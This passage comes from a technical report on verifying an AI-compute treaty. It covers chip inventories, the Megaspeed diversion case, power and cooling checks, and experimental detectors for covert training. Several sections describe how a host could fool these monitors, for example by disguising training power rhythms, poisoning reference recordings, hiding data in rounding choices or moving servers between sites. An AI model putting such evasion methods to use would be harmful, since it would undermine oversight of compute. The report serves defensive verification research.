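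An Nvidia official told Bloomberg that the warehouse hardware had not gone to China, but would not say whether the amount stored there matched the amount missing. In mid-November the company had said the chips were "where they are supposed to be". A month later it said it had identified "substantially" all of them and would visit again. If "substantially" all meant 99%, 1,360 chips would still be unaccounted for, 85 times the amount that would break Scher and colleagues' limit.

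Thairath Online notes that Bloomberg found no clear evidence of illegal transfers to China. Epoch AI includes the 50,000 chips in its list of allegedly diverted or missing hardware, but its model allows for the possibility that none were diverted.

Records from a single country or period can give a false picture of a buyer. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that trade records showed no shipments of advanced chips to Megaspeed after late July. But The Business Times reported $800 million in deliveries after the no-sell decision, and these also appear in shipping records. Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary imported Nvidia hardware between 2024 and 2026, which may explain some of the difference (The Straits Times' *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer*). An analyst who followed only the Malaysian subsidiary would have missed those imports.

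Hardware can also move without any customs record. Tom's Hardware's *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant* reports that by April 2026 a data-centre company owned by Bain Capital had ended Megaspeed's contract at a Malaysian site and given 68.4 megawatts of its capacity to another tenant. That is enough to power about 68,000 H100-equivalents, at 10 megawatts per 10,000. Any machines Megaspeed had there would have had to move, and a move within Malaysia would produce no import or export declaration.

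In December 2026 Reuters reported on internal Megaspeed documents that listed $13.3 billion in contracts for Nvidia hardware subject to US export controls (AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026)). The Straits Times' *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) explains that this total includes deposits, loans and linked transactions, and that about $300 million of it is for agreements between Megaspeed's own subsidiaries. A contract can also cover hardware not yet delivered. Subtracting the $4.6 billion of imports from the total therefore does not show how much hardware is missing.

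One entry is an order for 440 Blackwell "systems" at $1.52 billion. The price of about $3.5 million each suggests racks of 72 chips rather than servers of eight. The order would contain 31,680 accelerators at 72 chips per system, but only 3,520 at eight. The documents don't identify the final users or show that any hardware went to China, according to Mint's *Nvidia Blackwell's $3.6 billion deals*.

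The US Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist on 23 November 2026, along with Speedmatrix, an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore and four other entities. In a filing quoted by Eastland and Diaz in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*, the department cited a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved in the diversion" of advanced chips. The department was judging risk and did not have to prove that any particular chip had reached China. Alibaba denied ever diverting restricted chips.

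Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with US export controls. On 12 November it announced it had hired an American law firm to make a full inventory of its chips, though it did not disclose how many it owned or what US inspectors had examined. Malaysia's prime minister said there was no evidence of Megaspeed-related hardware leaving the country. His government is checking customs records to see whether any did.

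### A rack in Shanghai

Bloomberg found restricted hardware in China through bank records. In November 2026 it reported that Shanghai Shuoyao had offered a rack of 72 Blackwell chips as security for a loan of 96 million yuan. The rack was in a Shanghai data centre called the Yangtze River Delta Project, and the loan filings gave its serial number. Reporters looked up the number in a public warranty database, which listed the manufacturer, Gigabyte, and a model name that matched a 72-chip rack.

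Gigabyte at first refused to tell Bloomberg who had bought the rack, but later traced it to its Malaysian customer. The company had shipped the rack legally as a sample unit, with the required export permits and a signed promise not to divert it, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026). An auditor who checked those papers on the day of export would have found nothing wrong.

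Loan records are useful because borrowers write them to convince a bank that they have valuable hardware, which they might have every reason to disguise on a customs form. But borrowers can also exaggerate, by pledging a machine they don't have or pledging the same one twice. The warranty database can't settle this, because it shows which product a serial number belongs to but not where the product is. Inspectors would still have to look for the machine in the data centre.

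Loan records also cover only hardware used as collateral. The Straits Times reports that companies linked to Megaspeed's founder, Alice Huang, raised money against up to $270 million worth of AI equipment listed in Chinese central bank records. Much of it was listed at the same site. The project's plans describe space for up to 800,000 servers, and nobody outside the project knows how many are there.

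In a 2024 presentation to investors, Megaspeed showed an artist's impression of the site as its own largest data centre. Huang has ties to several companies that invested in the project, and Shanghai Shuoyao describes itself as one of Megaspeed's service providers. But Bloomberg, in a report carried by The Straits Times, says it has no evidence that Megaspeed itself diverted Nvidia hardware there. Megaspeed did not answer Bloomberg's questions about the project, and says Huang left the company in August 2025.

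Shanghai Kezhan, the company that received the "storage chassis", also borrowed against equipment at the site. Its loan documents describe a Blackwell server and 32 servers with H200 chips. The documents give model names but no serial numbers for the H200 servers, so reporters could not look them up in the warranty database or ask Gigabyte who had bought them.

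## Explaining a gap between the records and the count

Inspectors can combine an operator's records with their own count in an inventory balance, which gives the number of servers that should be on the floor. They start from the stock at the previous count, add what has arrived since, and subtract what the operator has shipped out or retired:

opening stock + receipts − shipments − retirements = expected stock

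Suppose the example site held 2,000 servers a year ago. Since then the operator has recorded 640 deliveries, sent 50 servers elsewhere and retired 30, so there should be

2,000 + 640 − 50 − 30 = 2,560 servers.

The inspectors count every server and find 2,520. The 40 missing servers should contain 320 accelerators, twenty times as many as Scher and colleagues would allow outside monitored facilities.

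Inspectors should compare serial numbers as well as totals, because undeclared servers can offset missing ones in the totals. If 52 declared servers are absent and 12 undeclared ones are present, the gap is still 40, but the inspectors have 64 machines to ask about. This section assumes that every server they found is on the list, which leaves 40 serial numbers to trace.

Any error in the opening figure also carries over into the balance. If nobody checked the 2,000 servers a year ago, 40 of them may never have existed. Every site will have this problem when a treaty takes effect, unless inspectors do a full count at the start.

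### Possible causes, and what would settle each

Honest operators lose track of equipment for ordinary reasons, and a dishonest operator will give the same reasons to explain a gap. Inspectors therefore need evidence that the operator could not have produced alone.

| Explanation for the missing servers | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|
| They are away for repair | the repair firm's receipt with serial numbers, and a visit to the firm |
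| They are in transit | the carrier's tracking data, and the servers' arrival soon afterwards |
| They are spares in a storeroom that nobody counted | a test of the servers in the storeroom |
| A leasing company took them back | the leasing company's records, and a check at the new address |
| The books and the count have different cut-off times | delivery and gate logs for the hours around the freeze |
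| A clerk entered a delivery twice | the original delivery note, and repeated serial numbers in the inventory |
| They failed and the operator scrapped them | the dead chips, or a recycler's list of serial numbers |
| They never reached the site | the warehouse receipt, the weight on the waybill, and the carrier's delivery record |
| Someone sold them or moved them to a secret site | camera footage, transport bookings, or a missing serial number that turns up elsewhere |

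An operator's claim that missing servers are in transit is easier to test than a claim that they are under repair. Servers that left Taiwan by air should arrive within days, so an operator can't claim for long that they are in transit. A repair receipt doesn't prove that the accelerators were sent for repair, since an operator could keep them and send empty casings to a cooperative repair firm. Inspectors would have to open the casings there to check.

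Suppose the operator's explanations hold up for 37 of the 40 servers. Ten were on a lorry at the time of the freeze, but the purchasing office had already entered them from the invoice. Eleven are at a repair firm, seven went back to a leasing company, four are in a storeroom, and a clerk entered a delivery of five twice. The other three are still missing, which is enough to break Scher and colleagues' rule.

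### Could the missing servers have failed?

An operator may claim that the missing servers broke down and were scrapped. Avellar and Grunewald cite a replacement rate of about 0.45% a year, which comes from *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan et al., 2025). Staff at Delta, the supercomputer studied in that paper, replaced four A100s in 895 days and two H100s in 146 days, for a total of six replacements in 11.7 million hours of chip time (about 1,336 chip-years).

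The replacement rate for the H100s alone was about 0.8% a year, but two replacements are too few for a firm estimate. Any true rate between 0.1% and 3% could easily have produced them. Delta's H100s were also new and often idle, averaging about 20% utilisation, so chips that train models around the clock may wear out faster.

Rates in other fleets have been very different. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) describes a cluster of 128 second-hand V100s in which one accelerator needed replacement in a year. TrendForce reports an estimate of 9% a year, extrapolated from 54 days of Meta's Llama 3 training. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses a rate of about 30% based on the Titan supercomputer, whose accelerators lasted 2.8 years on average.

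| Fleet | What the figure counts | Rate per year | Equivalent for the example site's 20,480 accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delta, A100s and H100s | replacements | 0.45% | 92 |
| Delta, H100s only | replacements | 0.8% | about 170 |
| 128 second-hand V100s | replacements | 0.8% | 160 |
| Meta, 16,384 H100s | interruptions due to chips or their memory | 9% | about 1,840 |
| Titan, 18,688 older chips | failures | 30% | about 6,100 |

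The Meta figure counts interruptions to a training run, which rarely mean that a chip is beyond repair. Delta's H100s logged 1,821 critical errors in 146 days, but staff replaced only two of the chips in that time. *DumpsterCluster* gives an annual failure rate of 6.25%, but only one of the eight failed parts it counts was an accelerator; five were ordinary processors and two were network cards. An operator who quoted that rate for accelerators would overstate their losses eightfold.

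The example site would take about three and a half years to lose 320 accelerators at Delta's failure rate but less than three weeks at Titan's, so inspectors can't reject the operator's claim on the failure rate alone. They can learn more from the pattern of the loss. Accelerators usually fail one at a time, in different servers, and a technician normally replaces the failed unit and leaves the server in its rack. Ninety-two such failures would leave the operator with 92 dead accelerators and no gap in the server count.

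To lose 40 whole servers this way, the operator would have to throw away many working accelerators. At about $250,000 each, the 40 servers would be worth $10 million, and their loss would be in addition to the 30 servers already recorded as retired. A fire or a coolant leak could destroy 40 servers together, but it would leave wreckage and probably an insurance claim. A treaty could make such losses easy to check by requiring operators to keep dead accelerators until an inspector has recorded them.

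### Why some nuclear gaps are normal

Nuclear inspectors also draw up balances, and they call the difference between the records and the count "material unaccounted for". Baker describes how they check a state's declared accounts by taking measurements on site. At a plant that handles plutonium as a liquid or powder, every measurement has some error and some material sticks to the equipment, so the records and the count almost never match exactly.

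Suppose a plant processes 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, and the standard error of its balance is 1%, or 80 kilograms. The IAEA's significant quantity for plutonium is 8 kilograms, roughly what a state would need for a first bomb. A discrepancy of 80 kilograms, ten times that amount, would be unremarkable at this plant. For inspectors to have a 95% chance of noticing a theft, with no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm, the theft would have to be about 3.3 standard errors, which is 264 kilograms or 33 significant quantities.

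Servers are easier to account for because inspectors can count them as whole items. If the records are correct and the inspectors count carefully, the gap is zero. Nuclear inspectors expect the same when they count whole items such as fuel assemblies. An AI inspectorate can therefore ask for an explanation of every missing server, without allowing for measurement error.

Inspectors can still miscount. If they overlook one server in a thousand, their count at the example site will be two or three servers short, as many as the smallest theft that matters under a strict treaty. But they can recheck the rack positions of the missing servers, whereas a nuclear inspector who repeats a measurement gets another uncertain number.

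### When inspectors have only a price

Measurement error returns if inspectors have to estimate the number of servers from their value. Suppose the operator's delivery records are missing, and customs records show only that it imported $200 million worth of servers during the year. If a server costs between $250,000 and $350,000, the operator received between

$200 million ÷ $350,000 ≈ 571 and $200 million ÷ $250,000 = 800 servers.

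The range is 229 servers wide, which is too wide to help explain a gap of 40. Both the 640 deliveries recorded in the books and the 600 that would account for the whole gap fall well within it. Inspectors would need to know the average price to within about $20,000 to tell 640 servers from 600, and to within about $1,500 to tell 640 from 637.

The estimate is less accurate when the servers are a mixture of models. IBTimes UK's *400 Restricted NVIDIA Servers Found at Firms Linked to Jensen Huang's Ex-Lover* reports a purchase of 28 Blackwell servers for nearly $15 million, or about $535,000 each. At that price, $200 million would buy only about 374 servers.

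The same problem would arise with Megaspeed's gap of about 50,000 chips. C4ADS gives the company's imports only by value, $4.6 billion. At eight chips per server and the prices assumed above, that could mean anywhere from 105,000 to 147,000 chips, a range nearly as wide as the gap. Bloomberg could find the gap because it had chip counts as well as their value.

### Records that share a source

The invoice, packing list, customs declaration and operator's inventory may all show 640 servers. This is reassuring only if different people counted the servers. If the seller wrote "640" on the invoice and everyone else copied it, the other three records add no evidence that the number is right.

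Suppose anyone who counts a shipment has a 1 in 20 chance of getting it wrong. If three people count it independently, the chance that all three are wrong is 1 in 8,000. If one person counts it and two copy the result, the chance that all three records are wrong is still 1 in 20. Copying also helps a forger, who only has to falsify the first document.

Inspectors should therefore ask how the writer of each record learned the number. A warehouse worker who scanned 640 serial numbers adds new evidence, and so does an airline that weighed the pallets. Baker and colleagues apply the same principle to verification as a whole, seeking "largely independent" methods that don't all fail together. One of these methods is to interview staff, including those who maintain and guard data centres. Forty servers with eight chips each weigh about five tonnes, so more than one person was probably involved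 in removing them from the building.

Serial numbers can link records kept by people who had no contact with each other. IBTimes UK describes an investigation that used serial numbers in financial filings to identify nearly 400 servers at three companies in China, much as Bloomberg traced the rack in Shanghai. If one of the 40 missing serial numbers appeared in such a filing, the operator could hardly maintain that the server had gone for scrap. The match would still not show who moved the server. It is also unclear when the servers in the investigation arrived in China.

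A balance can close even when hardware is missing. A host that has stolen 40 servers can raise the number of retirements in its books from 30 to 70:

2,000 + 640 − 50 − 70 = 2,520.

The count now matches the records exactly. Inspectors should therefore check recorded retirements and shipments even when there is no gap, because each one lowers the number of servers the host is expected to have.

An unrecorded purchase is harder to find. If the operator also bought 100 servers through another company and installed them elsewhere, they would appear in neither the records nor the count, so comparing the two would not reveal them. Nuclear inspectors had a similar problem. Baker found that a safeguards system designed around declared facilities repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones.

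### From a query to a finding

Baker and colleagues list several responses to ambiguous evidence, starting with a request for clarification. At the example site, the inspectors would give the operator the 40 serial numbers and a deadline, perhaps a week. Arms control treaties often set up a standing commission where the parties can raise such questions before making accusations.

Meanwhile, two inspectors can recheck the 40 rack positions in less than a day, at ten minutes per position. If they find servers that the first count missed, the inspectors should repeat the whole count, which would take ten of them another eleven days. The IAEA also sometimes retakes a facility's inventory when findings are ambiguous, which Baker and colleagues note is slow and costly.

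If the gap remains, the inspectorate could carry out a special inspection, which goes beyond the treaty's routine visits. Inspectors might visit the repair firm and the leasing company, or check a larger sample at the operator's other sites. Baker and colleagues point out that the cost of such an investigation also gives the host a reason to keep its records in order.

North Korea shows what can happen when a state refuses a special inspection. In 1992 it told the IAEA that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, and had done so only once, but the agency's analysis of samples indicated that it had separated plutonium several times. In February 1993 the agency asked for a special inspection of two sites it suspected of holding nuclear waste. North Korea refused, and in April the agency's board found it in non-compliance and referred the case to the United Nations Security Council.

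Baker and colleagues also suggest that in extreme cases the inspectorate could have the host switch off some or all of its AI computers during an investigation. This would be a poor response to missing servers, because switching off the 20,160 accelerators still on site would not stop the 320 missing ones from being used. It would also cost nearly $1 million a day at $2 an hour per chip, the rental price Baker and colleagues use in another calculation.

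A treaty would also need a deadline for each step in explaining a gap, because the missing chips could be used for a banned training run in the meantime. At half their peak speed, 320 H100s would need about 73 days to perform 10²⁴ operations, the level at which Scher and colleagues would ban a training run. The chips may have left the site months before the count. In the Megaspeed case, 26 months passed between the first known visit by a US official and the company's announcement of a full inventory. By then the Malaysian authorities had been investigating for months without establishing whether any hardware had been re-exported, according to Tom's Hardware.

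The inspectorate must also decide how many unexplained servers should trigger a formal investigation. Suppose it monitors 500 honest sites of this size, and ordinary errors leave an average of one server per site unexplained after the query and the recheck. If the errors are random, they follow the Poisson distribution, which gives the results below. The last column is for a dishonest site that has lost two servers to theft and also has the usual errors.

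| Unexplained servers that trigger an investigation | Honest sites under investigation, out of 500 | Chance of investigating the thief |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 316 | 100% |
| 2 or more | 132 | 100% |
| 3 or more | 40 | 63% |
| 4 or more | about 10 | 26% |
| 5 or more | 2 | 8% |

With a threshold of two, the inspectorate would catch every theft but would investigate more than a quarter of the honest operators every year. Raising the threshold to five would mean it rarely investigated honest operators, but it would miss the thief eleven times out of twelve. Better records would help more than any choice of threshold. If ordinary errors left only one server unexplained for every ten sites, the inspectorate could use a threshold of two to catch every thief while investigating only two or three honest sites.

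The inspectorate can use a different threshold for each step. It can send a query about a single missing server, since a query takes little effort and isn't an accusation, and reserve special inspections for larger or repeated gaps. For the final step, a treaty should allow two findings. "Unaccounted for" would mean that the host had failed to explain the loss by the deadline, which could itself be a breach. "Diverted" would require positive evidence, such as a missing server found at another site.

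A host that knows the thresholds can try to stay below them by taking a server or two from each of many sites, so the inspectorate should also apply a threshold to each operator's total gap across all its sites. Baker and colleagues suggest partial penalties for ambiguous cases, so that a host cannot build up a serious violation from many small ones without penalty.

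## What power, cooling and networks reveal about capacity and use

A site cannot run more accelerators than it can power and cool. Transformers and cooling plant are large, slow to install and hard to hide, so inspectors can use them to check a declaration without relying on the operator's inventory, which the operator can change to match the servers on the floor. This check gives a rough estimate of how much the site could compute. Inspectors need other methods, most of them still experimental, to find out what it actually computes.

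### Comparing the building with the declaration

Nvidia rates its own eight-H100 server at a maximum of about 10.2 kilowatts. The declared servers at the example site could therefore draw up to

2,560 × 10.2 kW ≈ 26 MW.

Cooling and power conversion losses might add 20%, bringing the total to about 31 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten's ratio of power to chips gives only about 20 megawatts. Inspectors should use the higher figure to check whether the building can run all the declared hardware at full power, and the lower one to estimate how many more chips it might support.

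| What inspectors examine | What the declaration implies |
|---|---|
| Circuits to each rack of four servers | 41 kilowatts |
| Supply to the server halls | 26 megawatts |
| Supply to the whole site | 31 megawatts |
| Cooling plant | capacity to remove 26 megawatts of heat |
| Network between the servers | 20,480 fast links, about 1,600 switches |

Inspectors can start at the grid connection, where the electricity company's contract and bills provide figures the operator did not write. They can then read the rating plates on the transformers and follow the supply to the racks. A rack wired for 10 kilowatts could not run even one of these servers at full power. Nearly all the electricity a server uses turns into heat, so the cooling plant gives a second estimate of power use. If the cooling water warms by 10°C in the halls, removing 26 megawatts takes about 620 litres a second. Inspectors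 can check the flow and the temperature rise with a flow meter and two thermometers.

The network row assumes one link per accelerator, as in Nvidia's own server, and 64-port switches in a common layout that lets all the chips communicate at full speed. Inspectors should also trace cables that leave the halls, since a thick bundle of fibre running to an undeclared building is a good reason to visit it. The layout also gives a hint about use, because large training jobs need fast links between servers and answering customers' questions needs far less. However, an operator might install fast links just to keep the option of training later.

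A power supply too small for the declared servers is strong evidence against the declaration. With 20 megawatts, the site could run only about 1,630 of the 2,560 servers at full power, so the rest would have to be switched off, slowed down or absent.

A supply larger than the declared servers need proves much less. If the site can draw 60 megawatts, it could run about 4,900 servers, or 2,340 more than the operator declared. But the operator may be planning to expand, or may have installed two complete supplies in case one fails. Two 31-megawatt supplies, each able to run all the declared servers, would have 62 megawatts of transformers between them. The wiring diagram should show whether both can feed the halls at once, and inspectors can search any hall that has power but no declared servers.

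Inspectors can also measure how much power the site draws. They could have the operator run every declared server at full load for a few minutes, then switch them all off and measure the remaining load. This would expose a large hidden cluster if it kept running, but would not reveal the theft of a few servers. A 1% error in a 31-megawatt reading equals the power draw of about 26 servers, while removing three would change the total by only about 0.1%.

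### Why power doesn't give a chip count

The overhead for cooling and power conversion varies from site to site. At the example site, every ten percentage points of overhead equals 2.6 megawatts, enough to power 256 servers, so inspectors who assume 20% overhead when the actual figure is 10% could miss a substantial hidden cluster. Ordinary servers in the same building add to the uncertainty, and Scher and colleagues propose that parties avoid housing them alongside AI chips.

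Servers that are boxed, or racked but switched off, draw no power. A host can also cap its chips' power, which usually reduces speed by a smaller percentage than it reduces power use. If a cap cut a server's power by 40% and its speed by 20%, the same 26 megawatts would run about 4,270 servers, which would do the work of about 3,400 at full speed.

Newer chips do more computation per unit of electricity. Nvidia rates its eight-B200 server at about 14.3 kilowatts, so the same 26 megawatts would run 1,826 of them. Their 14,600 chips would provide about 33,000 H100-equivalents at 16-bit precision, 62% more than the operator declared. Inspectors therefore have to identify the chips before they can estimate computing capacity from power use.

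### From capacity to training runs

Even if inspectors confirm every chip, they have not shown that the operator obeys a limit on training. Training jobs use only part of a chip's peak speed. At 40% utilisation, the example site performs

20,480 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 ≈ 8 × 10¹⁸ operations per second.

At that speed it would pass 10²² operations, the threshold above which Scher and colleagues require approval, in about 21 minutes, and 10²⁴, the threshold for their ban, in about 34 hours. In 90 days it could perform about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly sixty times that threshold, without anyone adding or moving a chip.

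A higher limit would make the count more informative. The site would need almost four years to reach 10²⁷ operations at 16-bit precision, or about two years at 8-bit with the same utilisation. A correct count would then be enough to show that the site could not have broken the limit on its own within a year.

Under the 10²⁴ ban, inspectors have to know what the chips were doing almost all the time. A banned run would take only 34 hours, or 1.6% of 90 days, so the operator could account for 98% of the site's computing and still have had time for one.

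### What Scher and colleagues would require

Article VII of Scher and colleagues' draft agreement, on chip use, requires parties to accept continuous on-site verification by methods that the treaty's technical body chooses and updates. That body may also restrict chips' speed, their numerical precision or the bandwidth between them to make permitted work easier to tell from prohibited work. At military and intelligence sites, foreign inspectors could have less physical access, with more automated checks. If the available methods can't provide enough assurance, the chips must be switched off and inspectors must verify that they stay off.

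| Method | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Resident inspectors and cameras | nuclear inspectors already use both |
| Operator's declaration of its workloads | possible now, but proves little alone |
| Measurements of power, heat and network traffic | sensors exist, but detection methods are experimental |
| Rerunning declared workloads | needs a data centre that both sides trust |
| Controls built into the chips | two to five years of development, by an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite |
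| Limits on bandwidth between chips | probably needs only minor changes to existing equipment |
| Verified power-off | possible now |

Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to verify that nobody is training a new model than to verify that an existing model is not doing dangerous work, such as AI research. The methods below mainly address training.

### Recognising training from its power use

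In April 2026, Ansari found no published false-alarm rates for detecting training from power use. He also warned that power use alone cannot distinguish training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. Researchers have since published several tests, but none were done at a working AI data centre.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200. They recorded the current while it ran 17 AI models and 25 other workloads, and their software distinguished training, other AI work and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. Training stands out mainly because the chip's current dips briefly each time it updates the model.

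They then tried to disguise training in four ways, which slowed it by 28% to 69%. They tested detection software on each disguise after it had learned from the other three, and it detected three of the four at least 99% of the time. The fourth disguise mixed ordinary queries with a light form of training that changes only a small set of added parameters. The software detected this one 48% to 88% of the time, depending on the model, and at least 98% of the time when it also looked specifically for the dip.

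Another approach is to record what the declared work looks like and treat anything else as suspicious. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this on one H200 with a small model. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary queries, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, 20,480 monitored chips would raise about 56,000 false alarms a day. Inspectors could ignore most of these by looking for alarms from many chips at once, which a large training run would cause.

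A dishonest host could spoil the comparison by training while inspectors make the reference recording. Kimpson's test set the alarm level from 28 minutes of recordings. Adding 90 seconds of training to those recordings hid a training run that shared the chip with ordinary queries. The monitor still recognised undisguised training, so a simple test would not have revealed the problem. Inspectors would have to control what the chip runs during the recording.

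A single meter on the building's supply would be far easier to install than thousands of probes. Large training jobs alternate between computing and exchanging results about once a second, and the site's power draw rises and falls with each cycle. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector that follows this rhythm even when it drifts. In simulations, it found at least 96% of undisguised runs within five minutes, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The meter needs to take only two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second.

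With a 1% false-alarm rate for each five-minute window, the detector would raise about three false alarms a day, so Kimpson and colleagues also combined the evidence over a whole day. The most effective disguise they found was to vary the amount of work between updates. The detector still caught 87% of runs disguised this way within a day, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per run. In a small experiment with real training, the disguise required 93% more computing to produce an equally good model. With that increase, a 34-hour run at the example site would take about 66 hours.

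These results depend on a simulated site. Kimpson and colleagues also tested training that used as little as a fifth of the AI power. A host could use an even smaller share, since 5% of the example site could pass 10²⁴ operations in about four weeks. Batteries between the chips and the meter could smooth out the rhythm, unless inspectors put another meter between the batteries and the chips. Other regular workloads can also trigger the detector, as can small training runs that the treaty permits.

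Total electricity use gives another, weaker check. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) derives an upper limit on the amount of hidden computing consistent with a power record. Kimpson and colleagues consider this kind of limit weak against a host trying to cheat. One difficulty is that switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic roughly doubles the operations a chip can do with the same electricity.

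### Checking logs by rerunning the work

Operators already keep logs of which jobs ran on which servers and when. But a host that hides a training run can also falsify the logs, so inspectors need a way to check the entries.

The idea of verifying training from evidence that inspectors can test later goes back to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023). In its design, chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model in their memory. The developer keeps enough information about each training run to prove how it produced that snapshot. Inspectors also monitor the chip supply so that nobody can avoid the system by collecting untracked chips.

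To check a declared training run, inspectors can choose two snapshots at random, start from the earlier one, and repeat the training between them with the declared code and data. The result should match the later snapshot. Inspectors can check ordinary queries by giving the same model the same inputs and comparing the answers.

Inspectors would need to rerun only a small sample of the declared work. Suppose the operator declares that every server did nothing but answer queries for 90 days, and keeps one record per server per hour, about 5.5 million in all. If it secretly used the whole site for a 34-hour training run, 1.6% of those records must be false. Rerunning the work described in 187 randomly chosen records would give inspectors a 95% chance of finding at least one false record, and a single server could do that in eight days.

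This calculation holds only if a false record cannot pass the rerun. But an operator could declare only genuine work and exaggerate how long it took. If the chips answered 90 days' worth of declared queries in 88 days, every answer would match and the operator would have two days of chip time for undeclared work. To detect this, inspectors would have to know to within 1.6% how fast the work could have run. Baker and colleagues list this kind of estimate as an unsolved research problem, along with detecting code and data designed to fool partial reruns.

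The reruns also need a data centre that both sides trust, because they involve the operator's models and its customers' data. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls this "a tall order". Results can differ slightly even if the operator declared the original run truthfully, because computers round numbers and the order of calculations affects the rounding. Exact matches are possible if both runs use the same hardware, software and grouping of queries.

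### Recording traffic at the outer link

Inspectors could make false logs harder to write by recording everything that enters or leaves the cluster. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a gateway on every connection to the outside world. It would work as follows:

1. The gateway replaces parts of each data packet's header that could carry a hidden message, using random numbers that both sides helped to generate.
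2. It sends packets on a fixed schedule, so that the host cannot signal through their timing.
3. It calculates a hash of the contents, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data.
4. The inspectors receive only the hashes, while the host keeps the original data and watches a copy of the hash traffic to make sure nothing else gets out.
5. Later the inspectors pick hashes at random, and the host must supply the matching data to a secure facility for a rerun.

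Because the hashes fix the data in advance, the host cannot invent new answers when inspectors arrive. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of the records were false, 3,200 random challenges would have a 96% chance of detecting at least one of them. Under deliberately wasteful assumptions, a site with 100,000 chips would have to store about 1,260 petabytes of its own data a year, on hard drives costing about €22.5 million. At the same rate, drives for the example site would cost about €4.6 million.

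The main weakness is that the answers can carry hidden data. If reruns allow for small rounding differences, a host can encode about 0.1 bits per token (a word or piece of a word) by choosing between slightly different answers. If the example site produced 2,000 tokens per chip per second, it could leak about 4 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in 23 days. Making the calculations exactly repeatable would largely close this channel.

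Cankaya and colleagues have simulated the gateway in software but have not built it. They report that the simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical data-centre link carries 100 gigabits. They argue that existing equipment could reach the necessary speed, but the complete system still needs testing. The gateway is designed to stop a host from sending out the results of hidden work, but the host could still train a model and use it inside the building. Someone could also carry the model out on a disk, so the design depends on guards or other physical monitoring.

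### Limiting bandwidth or switching the chips off

A treaty could also make large training runs impractical by slowing the connections between chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests putting chips in groups of 128, with fast links inside each group but very slow links to the outside. The slow links could carry answers to customers but would be too slow for the updates that chips exchange during training.

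If each chip produces 2,000 tokens per second and each token takes 200 bytes, a wasteful figure used by Cankaya and colleagues, a group of 128 chips needs about 51 megabytes per second to send its answers. Training a model with 100 billion parameters across several groups might require sending 200 gigabytes after each update. That would take about 65 minutes over a link of that speed, while a training step normally takes seconds.

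Inspectors could verify such a limit by examining cables and switches, without access to the operator's code. But developers are finding ways to train models while exchanging data less often, which would make the limit less effective. A single group of chips could also train a model by itself. At 40% utilisation, 128 H100s would pass 10²² operations in about 55 hours and 10²⁴ in seven and a half months, so inspectors would still need some check on what each group does.

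If the chips are switched off, inspectors don't need to identify what they are computing. Koopmanschap and Barten treat complete shutdown as the reliable last resort, because an operator can cut the power to a whole facility from one point. Inspectors would lock the switches open, disconnect generators and batteries, and put a meter on the supply. The meter should then read almost zero, so even a single running server, drawing 10 kilowatts, would be noticeable. On an ordinary day, that draw would be too small to notice in the site's 31 megawatts. But the meter would not detect someone removing a switched-off server to use it elsewhere, so inspectors would also have to make sure that every server stayed in its rack.

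## Keeping a count valid between visits

A count is valid only for the day inspectors made it. The host can move a server to another building the next morning, and inspectors may not find out until their next visit, which could be a year away. A host with several sites can also show inspectors the same server at each one in turn.

### One server at two sites

Suppose an operator declares two sites like the example, with 2,560 servers each, but has secretly sent 120 of the first site's servers elsewhere. Inspectors announce that they will visit the first site on Monday and the second a week later. The operator moves 120 servers from the second site to the first before Monday and returns them after the visit. One or two lorries can carry them, since they weigh about 130 kilograms each, or 15.6 tonnes in total. The inspectors find 2,560 servers at each site because they have counted the same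 120 twice.

The operator would have to relabel the borrowed servers before each visit. That is plausible, since the group in the Super Micro case allegedly reused relabelled replicas for a second check four months after the first. Inspectors could catch this by recording each chip's public key, because the same key would turn up at both sites. For older chips that have no usable key, inspectors have to prevent the servers from being moved between sites.

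The surest way to keep movements between sites from invalidating a count is to count all of an operator's sites at once. But a full count of one site takes ten inspectors eleven days, so counting five sites at once would take fifty inspectors. An option that needs fewer inspectors is to freeze all movements between the sites from the same minute, send a full team to one site, and post a few inspectors at the gates of the others.

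Short notice also helps. Baker notes that the IAEA's stronger agreements, the Additional Protocols, allow some inspections of declared nuclear facilities at two hours' notice, while older agreements required 24 hours. If a crew needs half an hour to take a server out of its rack, removing 120 servers in two hours would take thirty crews, not counting the time to load the lorries, while a handful of crews could do it in a full day.

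The host should also have to commit to its figures before it knows which site the inspectors will visit. Under a "mailbox" system like the IAEA's, the operator would file the inventory of every site at a fixed hour each day, and the inspectorate would choose a site only afterwards. An operator that is 120 servers short would have to say in advance which site they are at, so it could not wait for the inspectors to choose one site and then claim the servers are at another.

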